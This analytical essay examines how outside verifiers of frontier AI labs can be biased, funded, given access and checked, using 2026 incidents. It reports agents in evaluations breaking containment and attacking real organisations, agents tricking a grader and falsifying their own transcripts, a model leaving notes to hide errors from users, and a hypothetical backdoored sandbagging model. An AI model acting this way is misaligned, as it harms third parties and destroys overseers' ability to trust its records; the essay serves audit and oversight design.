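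Choosing the certifier can bias the result even if every certifier is honest. Suppose five certifiers weigh the evidence differently, and each has a 30% chance of passing a borderline model. If their judgements are independent, a lab that can quietly try one after another until one passes the model has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting a certificate, compared with 30% for a lab that can ask only one.

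The essay instead proposes requiring labs to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the lab carefully even though the lab is its customer. This seems to suit harms that happen soon, can be traced to the model and cost less than the insurer can pay. It would do little about a false pass that only inflates a published score, since nobody would make a claim.

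Supporters of licensing mostly accept that paying and choosing the verifier can bias the result. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require licensed verifiers for the largest labs. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes that labs must achieve, so the company that builds a model neither writes the standard nor tests against it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also wants the government to authorise and oversee the certifiers. A certifier that passed a dangerous model to please one lab would then risk losing its licence and the business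 of every other lab.

The strength of this threat depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a certifier expects to earn $5 million from a lab over the next few years and will lose all of it if it fails the lab's model. If its licence is worth $20 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of losing the licence over a false certificate is above 25%. Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certification, but under the old rules hardly anyone repeated their measurements. The supporters' reply is therefore persuasive only if the government, or someone it trusts, regularly checks the certifiers' work.

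Public companies generally hire and pay their auditors, although they don't get to decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, as a 2026 Fortune commentary supporting the FRONTIER Act points out. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party directly hired its auditor, and they thought the checks on auditors were often fairly weak.

### Why a bounty for violations can backfire

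*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how the government can destroy the market for good audits by rewarding certifiers for each violation they catch. Such rewards are an obvious remedy if certifiers go easy on their customers.

In the model, an auditor loses 1 unit per client, before any reward, if it invests in good methods, and breaks even if it does cheap audits that catch nothing. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to work safely. Some companies always work safely and some never do, but the important ones work safely only when they have a good auditor.

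Suppose the government pays auditors 3 units for every violation they catch. Good auditors do well at first because there are plenty of violations to catch. Then companies learn to comply whenever they expect a good auditor. The good auditors still prevent violations, but they are paid only for catching them, so they now lose 1 unit on every client and leave the market or switch to cheap audits. Companies can then safely break the rules again.

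Bova recommends paying auditors unless the government finds evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same payment of 3 units, a good auditor whose clients all behave earns 2 units per client after its costs. A low-quality auditor with careless clients earns 3, but loses the payment whenever the government discovers its failure. The good auditor earns more on average as long as the government discovers more than a third of those failures.

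This is a theoretical result, and it assumes a government that can monitor the market closely. The main version of the model has 50 AI companies, and the benefit of good incentives weakens when there are only about ten. That is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where a handful of labs do most of the development. In the model, encouraging audits can also slow companies down for little gain when the risks are low.

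The bonus in Gujarat followed much the same principle as Bova's recommendation. Auditors earned as much for an accurate reading from a clean plant as for one from a dirty plant. But a verifier of training tasks who earned $500 per defect would lose that income if the vendor improved its work, and the easiest way to replace it would be to report arguable faults. The audits of SWE-Bench Pro showed that people can disagree about which tasks are broken.

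### Who funds evaluators now

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an assessor may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

METR avoids that problem by accepting no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (the units in which labs charge for use). CNBC reports that METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 review of the attack on Hugging Face. It can afford this because donors fund it. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

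Even an evaluator that takes no money from labs can depend on them. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free access give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some lab employees and that some of its people have close personal relationships with lab staff. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against possible bias. It sometimes evaluates models after their release without the developer's involvement, and a lab can't withhold access to a model that anyone can download. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek this way in early 2025, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists them separately from its partnerships.

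Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits. He told Fortune (2026) that the institute has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier labs, though not from executives. He presents these donors as people who know the companies' problems and want more accountability. That may well be true, but lab employees often own shares in their employer. METR, by contrast, says it takes no payment from lab employees.

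Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays them directly, and Accenture already had a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, promoting the lab's AI tools to other companies. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not address the conflict. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, because an auditor may go easy on the accounts to protect a larger consulting contract. No such rule covers AI evaluators. Anthropic said in September that there was no settled system for funding this work, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

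Labs can also put pressure on evaluators by limiting how much time they have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five working days but was given only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

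### Who decides what the public hears

In OpenAI's standard arrangement, assessors sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings to the company before publishing them. OpenAI says it reviews the findings to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has published give it broader power. They require written approval for any publication, and they define confidential information to include the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI points to several critical topics on which assessors have published, such as scheming, so it has not used this power to suppress everything. But outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, it has kept from being published.

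METR negotiated a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. A company could therefore withhold damaging non-public evidence, but according to METR it had no editorial control and could not change the report's conclusion.

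By mid-November OpenAI had agreed to embed assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

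Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is better than requiring written approval for everything, because readers can at least see where something is missing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and resolving disputes. But the first engagements are short. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, so both organisations will presumably want OpenAI to invite them back. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the primary audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire less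 independent still, though it will also publish its findings.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

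OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company suspected the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

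The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

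Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can have good motives and still break a rule about confidential information. Whichever is right, evaluators may learn less from employees, who are safest saying as little as possible to outsiders if they don't know what the three did wrong. According to CNBC, Balesni said some former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

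In an open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon embedded auditors, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It later signed agreements with METR and the other three, so the researchers' worst fears about METR have not come true.

The rules for conversations between assessors and employees are now clearer but stricter. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not an employee who wants to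 report something without the company knowing.

### Remedies and the biases they answer

Random assignment prevents a lab or vendor from picking a lenient verifier. In Gujarat, the researchers randomly assigned plants to certified audit firms that had volunteered, in proportion to each firm's capacity. Something similar would be fairly easy for training tasks like the rent task, which many programmers could check. For rarer skills, choosing randomly between two or three organisations would achieve less, but it would still stop a lab from consulting all of them and publishing only the most favourable report.

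Paying verifiers from a pooled fund addresses their fear of losing a client's money. Labs could pay a levy in proportion to their size, and a body they do not control could pay the verifiers. The fee has to cover the work, as it did in the trial, where the central fund paid nearly twice the going rate. However, a pool would not have removed METR's reason for cordiality, because METR depends on the labs for access. To address that dependence, a verifier needs a right to see the material for a fixed period, whatever its last report concluded.

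Repeat checks catch careless or lenient verifiers and make the threat of losing a licence credible. Repeat checks of tasks could be cheap, since Rajan's attack on 49 tasks cost about $6 in model fees. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for the inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A lab could plant 20 faults, such as the hidden test that calls `is_leap`, in a batch of tasks that a vendor's certifier is about to inspect. A certifier that catches 80% of such faults would miss ten or more of the 20 only about once in 400 times. The party whose work is under inspection must not plant the faults, because it could warn the verifier.

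Rotating verifiers limits familiarity, which matters because people find it harder to judge colleagues they have worked with for years. The evidence for rotation is weaker. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, and the auditors still misreported, perhaps because a reputation for leniency helped them win the next client. Rotation also discards what a verifier has learned about a lab, and a new verifier may need months to learn how the lab trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes a long time to learn about a client.

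Giving the verifier a right to publish prevents the lab from choosing which findings become public. The right should cover the conclusion, the limits on the verifier's access and the existence of every redaction. The lab should still be able to protect passwords, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The contract should also set a deadline for the lab's review, because otherwise the lab could delay a report until after the model's release instead of suppressing it.

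## What a verifier must see, and how secrets could be protected

A right to publish is of little use to a verifier who has seen only the finished model. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives a few outside evaluators deep access to information that it can't publish.

How much a verifier needs to see depends on the claim being checked. To check that the rent task's hidden tests reject wrong repairs, a verifier needs only the task's files. It can submit a wrong repair, such as the every-fourth-year rule, and see whether it passes. To check that the lab never rewarded its model for hardcoding the dates, the verifier also needs the rollouts. To judge how well the lab responded to hardcoding, the verifier must know what the staff saw and did. Alex Meinke's three levels of access to a training run roughly follow this order.

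### Testing unfinished models

At the first level, the verifier tests checkpoints without seeing any training data, tasks or algorithms. In the simpler version, the verifier sends a fixed set of tests, and the lab runs them on its checkpoints and returns the rollouts. In the other, the lab lets the verifier query the checkpoints directly. Meinke considers direct access strictly more useful because the verifier can follow up on a strange answer. It also requires less trust, because when the lab runs the tests, the verifier has to believe that the rollouts came from the right checkpoints and that the lab returned all of them. The lab also gets a copy of the tests, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that companies often won't promise not to train on an evaluator's material.

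Testing checkpoints can show that a tendency grew, or came and went, during training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for as RL progresses. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed that trend. Early tests may also be safer, because if a model picks up a bad tendency before it becomes dangerously capable, a verifier can catch it in a checkpoint too weak to do much harm.

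The results apply only to the verifier's own tests, though. If a checkpoint hardcodes answers to a date problem the verifier wrote, it has probably learned to cheat somewhere, but the test can't show which of the lab's tasks taught it to, or whether it cheated during training and was rewarded. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote about being evaluated less often than GPT-5.5 did, and Meinke suspects that it now recognises such tests so easily that it doesn't need to say so.

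At this level, a lab mainly exposes the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could use in bulk to train an imitation. A lab that runs the tests itself also has to run an outsider's code on its own systems. Meinke suggests having AI agents scan the code first.

### Inspecting data, tasks and rollouts

The second level covers what went into training. From least to most sensitive, this material consists of the examples the model learned to imitate, the RL environments and their graders, and the rollouts with their scores and other records.

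A verifier with access to the environments and graders can examine private tasks the way Rajan and Gabor examined public ones. The rollouts also show the tricks that the lab's own model found, including any that a public model would miss. They can show whether the model reasoned about deceiving its trainers on real training tasks and whether it was rewarded for doing so.

An inspection could also reveal hidden behavior that the lab planted in its model. Meinke gives the example of a lab that, perhaps to avoid government scrutiny, trains its model to do AI research badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. People testing the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but the training data must contain it. The verifier would need to see all the data, because a lab that had planted a phrase would be unlikely to volunteer the files containing it.

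To interpret the rollouts, the verifier has to know some of the lab's methods, such as how many attempts the lab compares at a time and whether it filters out hardcoded ones before updating the model. The verifier has to ask the lab about these methods because the files may look the same either way.

Even with complete data, a verifier can't tell whether a model shows no alarming reasoning because it never had alarming thoughts or because the lab kept retraining it until the lab stopped seeing them.

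### Reviewing the lab's decisions

At the third level, the lab gives the verifier a log of what staff noticed during training and how they responded. For example, staff might have noticed unstable training, an alarm from a safety test, or something worrying in the model's reasoning, and responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint, repairing an environment or adding new training examples.

If the staff notice hardcoding in the rent task, they can repair the hidden tests and restart from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to hardcode. Or they can leave the tests unchanged and train the model on examples of honest repairs, in which case the task still rewards hardcoding. The log would record which they chose. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a more serious case that OpenAI published. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions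 for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer would want to know what OpenAI changed in response, and how many similar changes it had already made.

A log can support a lab's claim that it never trained its model on tidied-up reasoning, but only if the log is complete. The lab writes the log itself, so it could leave things out. Comparing the log with the checkpoints and the data would expose some omissions, and reading messages between staff would expose others. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, says none of OpenAI's new outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack.

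There is also no agreed standard for judging a complete log. Nobody knows how many corrections a lab can make before it is effectively training the model to look harmless. Meinke would like a very general measure that labs could report and compare, but he doesn't expect agreement on one until outsiders have seen some logs.

He thinks labs will find a redacted log much easier to share than training data. That is probably true of most entries, but a single line about a successful change to the training method could be worth more to a competitor than thousands of rollouts.

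### Secrets in bulk and secrets in a sentence

Meinke distinguishes information that is valuable only in large quantities, such as rollouts, training examples and raw reasoning, from information that fits in a few sentences. The second kind includes details of the algorithm, the model's design and the names of the companies that supply its RL data.

Restricted machines protect large secret datasets well. Suppose a lab has a million rollouts that average 80 kilobytes each, or 80 gigabytes in all. The verifier works on the lab's computers and can export 10 megabytes a day, which is plenty for notes and charts. Exporting all the rollouts would take about 22 years. But a sentence explaining how the lab filters bad attempts is about 100 bytes, and the verifier can remember it.

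Labs therefore mostly rely on contracts to protect the short secrets. Brundage and colleagues also describe precautions used in other industries. When one company considers buying another, it may appoint a "clean team" to read the confidential files and keep that team away from competitive decisions. An audit can also be divided so that nobody sees all of it. These measures reduce the number of people who could leak a secret, but anyone who has seen it still knows it.

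The labs are worried about this kind of leak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also stop verifiers from learning from several labs at once, which is one of the best arguments for using outside verifiers. A watching employee might also discourage other staff from speaking frankly.

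A lab can also withhold the secret from the verifier. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's staff at Anthropic can't see the model's architecture. That should matter little for checking tasks, since a verifier doesn't need to know how a model is built to see that a grader accepts wrong answers. Hiding how the lab filters attempts would matter much more.

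In principle, a computer could check a secret without showing it to the verifier. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and the British AISI that used secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a chip whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The trial was meant to protect both the lab's model and the evaluator's tests, but so far it has covered only small systems that are not in real use. The verifier would also have to know in advance what to look for, because a program that returns only a verdict will not reveal problems it wasn't designed to detect.

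### Starting with less

Meinke's suggestions for starting small, such as sharing an old run or only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints, limit what a verifier can conclude. The data between two checkpoints could show what caused one change, but would reveal little about the rest of the run. An old run's secrets have lost much of their value, so the verifier could examine it more deeply. However, the findings wouldn't certify the current model, because the lab has probably changed its tasks since then.

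The most protective option keeps all the data inside the lab. The verifier writes instructions for a grading model, such as "score from 0 to 10 how strongly this attempt relies on fixed answers for particular dates". The lab runs them over its rollouts and sends back only the scores. If nearly all the scores are low, either hardcoding is rare or the instructions are bad, and the verifier can't tell which without reading some of the rollouts. Meinke's compromise is for the lab to return only the highest-scoring rollouts and those on which two grading models disagree most. The verifier could also send 50 rollouts with known hardcoding for the lab to mix in. If those got low scores, the instructions would need work. A dishonest lab could still defeat this check by recognising the 50 rollouts or inventing the scores.

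### Checking 10,000 tasks by drawing 300

Suppose a lab says that its model can pass fewer than 1% of its 10,000 training tasks by cheating. A verifier can check this by inspecting 300 tasks drawn at random. If exactly 1% of the tasks were cheatable, a sample of that size would contain none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). So if the verifier finds no cheatable tasks, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The same sample size would be enough for a million tasks, because the total hardly affects the result.

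An honest lab could easily fail this test. If 0.5% of the tasks are cheatable, the lab's claim is true, but the draw has only a 22% chance of containing no defects. The test could allow one defect, but it would then need a draw of 473 tasks to give the same confidence.

The calculation is worthless if the lab picks the sample. The lab could repair 300 tasks and hand those over while 20% of the other 9,700 remained cheatable. To prevent this, the lab can first give the verifier a list of all 10,000 tasks with a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the task's files. The verifier then draws the sample at random, and the lab can't swap or repair a task without getting caught.

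The task list might be incomplete. To check, the verifier could draw 300 attempts at random from the training log and look up their tasks on the list. If all the tasks are there, unlisted tasks probably account for less than 1% of the attempts. This works only if the log is complete, so the verifier could compare it with records of how much computing the lab used. Sampling attempts rather than individual tasks also helps because labs may use some tasks far more than others, and 1% of the tasks could produce much more than 1% of the rewards.

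The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every cheatable task in the draw. If the check catches only some of them, a clean result means less:

| Share of cheatable tasks the check catches | What 300 clean tasks show, with 95% confidence | Clean tasks needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | Below 1% | About 300 |
| 50% | Below 2% | About 600 |
| 25% | Below 4% | About 1,200 |
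| 10% | Below 10% | About 3,000 |

Rajan's attack on SWE-bench Verified found 14 exploitable tasks, five of them only in a second round, so a verifier who stopped after one round would have caught at most 64% of the exploitable tasks. With a check that misses this many, finding no exploitable tasks among 300 would support only the claim that fewer than about 1.5% of tasks are exploitable. A verifier can estimate how many defects a check misses by planting known ones. The next model may also be able to exploit a task that today's model can't, so the certificate should state the model used and the date.

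At Rajan's prices, attacking 300 tasks would cost less than $40 in model fees. If people spent three hours on each task, as they did for Terminal-Bench, the work would take 900 hours.

Sampling protects most of the lab's bulk secrets, since the verifier sees only 3% of the tasks. It does much less to protect a secret that can be stated in a sentence, such as the mix of tasks. If 20% of the lab's tasks involve spreadsheets, the share in a random sample of 300 will usually be between 15% and 25%. The verifier would then have a good idea of what the lab is training its next model to do.

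### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a lab deserves. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more and deeper audits. The level descriptions mention training logs and training data but not RL environments, so the last column is an interpretation.

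| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Are training tasks included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its reasoning, a few internal documents | Most of what the lab says | No, the lab only makes statements about its training |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, subsets of training data, computing records, interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the lab isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Only if they are in the subsets |
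| AAL-3, high | Several years | The model's internals, all training data, any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Yes, by implication |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very little, since the methods assume the lab will cheat if it can | Yes, by implication |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that existed. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

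For training tasks, the weak point of AAL-2 is its assumption that the samples are representative, which a verifier can't rely on if the lab picks the 300 tasks. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure, but ask for such safeguards only at the highest levels. Random sampling of tasks can start at a lower level, because drawing them at random from a fingerprinted list takes almost no effort. Proving that the list is complete still requires the computing records and monitoring of a higher level.

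In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. By November, OpenAI had agreed to provide some of this access. According to terms that thezvi quotes, it will show Apollo Research selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its interventions during training, which include something from each of Meinke's three levels. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest RL run so far. UA.News reports that Apollo will also see the rewards and any available reasoning from RL runs, but that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.

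This covers similar material to AAL-2 but is much narrower, since AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices. None of the assessments aims to certify training tasks. METR might well notice false passes while looking for misbehaviour in the rollouts, but that would not give a defect rate for the tasks. Transluce comes closer to checking the tests themselves, as it will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, but these evaluations are separate from the tasks OpenAI trains on.

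### Tasks the lab bought from someone else

A lab that wants to show its tasks to a verifier may not be free to include the ones it bought from vendors. An exclusive deal stops the vendor from selling a task to others, but doesn't in itself stop the lab from showing it to a verifier. A separate confidentiality clause could, and the vendor has reason to want one, particularly for tasks it hopes to sell again. The vendor may also have promised confidentiality to others, such as a company whose private code it bought to build the tasks.

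There seems to be no public evidence on how common such clauses are, or whether one has ever kept a verifier out. Barber and Denain's interviewees discussed exclusivity and prices, but the study quotes no contract wording. The nearest evidence is that Anthropic withholds customer data from METR, which shows that even generous access can exclude material involving a third party, but not what vendors' contracts contain.

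If such clauses are common, they would undermine the sampling test. Suppose contracts cover 4,000 of the lab's 10,000 tasks, and the verifier draws 300 from the other 6,000 and finds no defect. The result gives no information about the 4,000, so in the worst case over 40% of all the tasks could be cheatable. The lab also knows least about how these bought tasks were made. A verifier should at least report how many tasks it was not allowed to sample.

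A clause in new contracts could solve most of this by letting the lab show tasks to a verifier who accepts the same duty of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues describe similar "flow-down" agreements, which pass an auditor's obligations on to its subcontractors. Most specialist vendors depend on very few customers, so they could hardly refuse a large lab that insisted on such a clause. For tasks sold to several labs, the vendor could hire the verifier itself and give every buyer the result, so that no lab would have to reveal what it had bought. But the vendor has no rollouts from the labs' newest models, so that check would miss any tricks only those models can find.

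Old contracts are harder to fix because the vendor must agree to change them. A lab that doesn't want to be inspected could also use them as an excuse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A contract signed before anyone proposed outside checks might be adequate justification, but it would be a weak one if the lab kept signing new contracts on the same terms.

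## Whether outside verifiers are competent and numerous enough

Even a verifier with full access, no stake in the result and a right to publish can do the work badly. In 2026, models in several tests run by outside evaluators acted against real people and organisations, partly because of how the evaluators had set up the tests.

### The tests that Irregular ran

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, runs simulated computer networks that labs use to measure how well their models can hack. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Labs switch off many safeguards for these tests to find out what the model could do without them, which is safe only if the model can't reach real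 systems.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three labs reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular ran the environment, and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, although the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. Irregular had also given one fictional target the same name as a real company's website.

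In six runs, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The first incident happened in April, but nobody noticed until 23 July, when Anthropic began searching its old transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could contact had detected nothing.

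The fault went unnoticed for about three months, and the lab found it before the firm that ran the tests did. Anthropic lists several checks that could have caught it earlier, such as testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs live, and reading more transcripts afterwards. Either company could have done most of these, and each may have assumed the other had.

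Reading a few transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem, since only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed went wrong, or about one in 23,500. But the internet connection was open whether or not a model used it, so someone could have found it by trying to load an outside website from one of the test machines. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing internet access during testing was a matter of "basic control measures".

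A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Irregular said that the incident at Meta came from the same fault. The incident OpenAI reported on 4 August also happened in an environment that Irregular operated. When several labs use the same verifier, one mistake can affect all of them, just as a defect in a resold task reaches every buyer. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new way to contain them.

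*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) uses these incidents to argue for licensed verifiers. The paper is right that the public learned of them only because the labs chose to disclose them. But the faulty environment belonged to an outside firm, and a lab discovered the fault. The incidents are therefore at least as strong a reason to check the evaluators' own environments as to give evaluators more of the work.

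### The AI Security Institute's runs

AISI is a government body, so it does not risk losing a contract with a lab. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times in all to compare two simulated networks. It built the set-up itself and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

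The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. The problem was discovered much faster than Irregular's fault, but through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already had tighter network controls in its other evaluations.

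A mistake in the task's prompt also led the agent, in a number of runs, to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed. It now plans extra checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

A short trial would probably have revealed the problem, provided that somebody read the transcripts. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) included unauthorised actions. If that rate held from the start, there was about a 90% chance that at least one of ten trial runs would have included them. The true chance may be lower, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

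### What METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents had behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two outside groups published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

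The outside team had three members, two from METR and one from Redwood. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to spend two days at OpenAI and first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

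To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But they couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The outsiders concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had already decided, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the way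 the task requires.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. They thought the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they didn't submit these answers and instead attacked a real company, largely to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers would have passed.

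The evaluation contained impossible tasks and a grader that could pass incorrect solutions. Outsiders have found the same defects in public coding benchmarks. A careful check beforehand could have caught the grader's weakness, but the impossible tasks are harder to identify because even an expert may struggle to tell whether a flaw in a program can be exploited.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the record showed one command when a different one had run. The cases they found were small and obvious tests. But a verifier who relies on rollouts can no longer assume the record is accurate, even if the lab hands over every file unaltered.

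These conclusions about motives rest mostly on the agents' written reasoning. That seems fairly good evidence here, since the agents planned their cheating openly and showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

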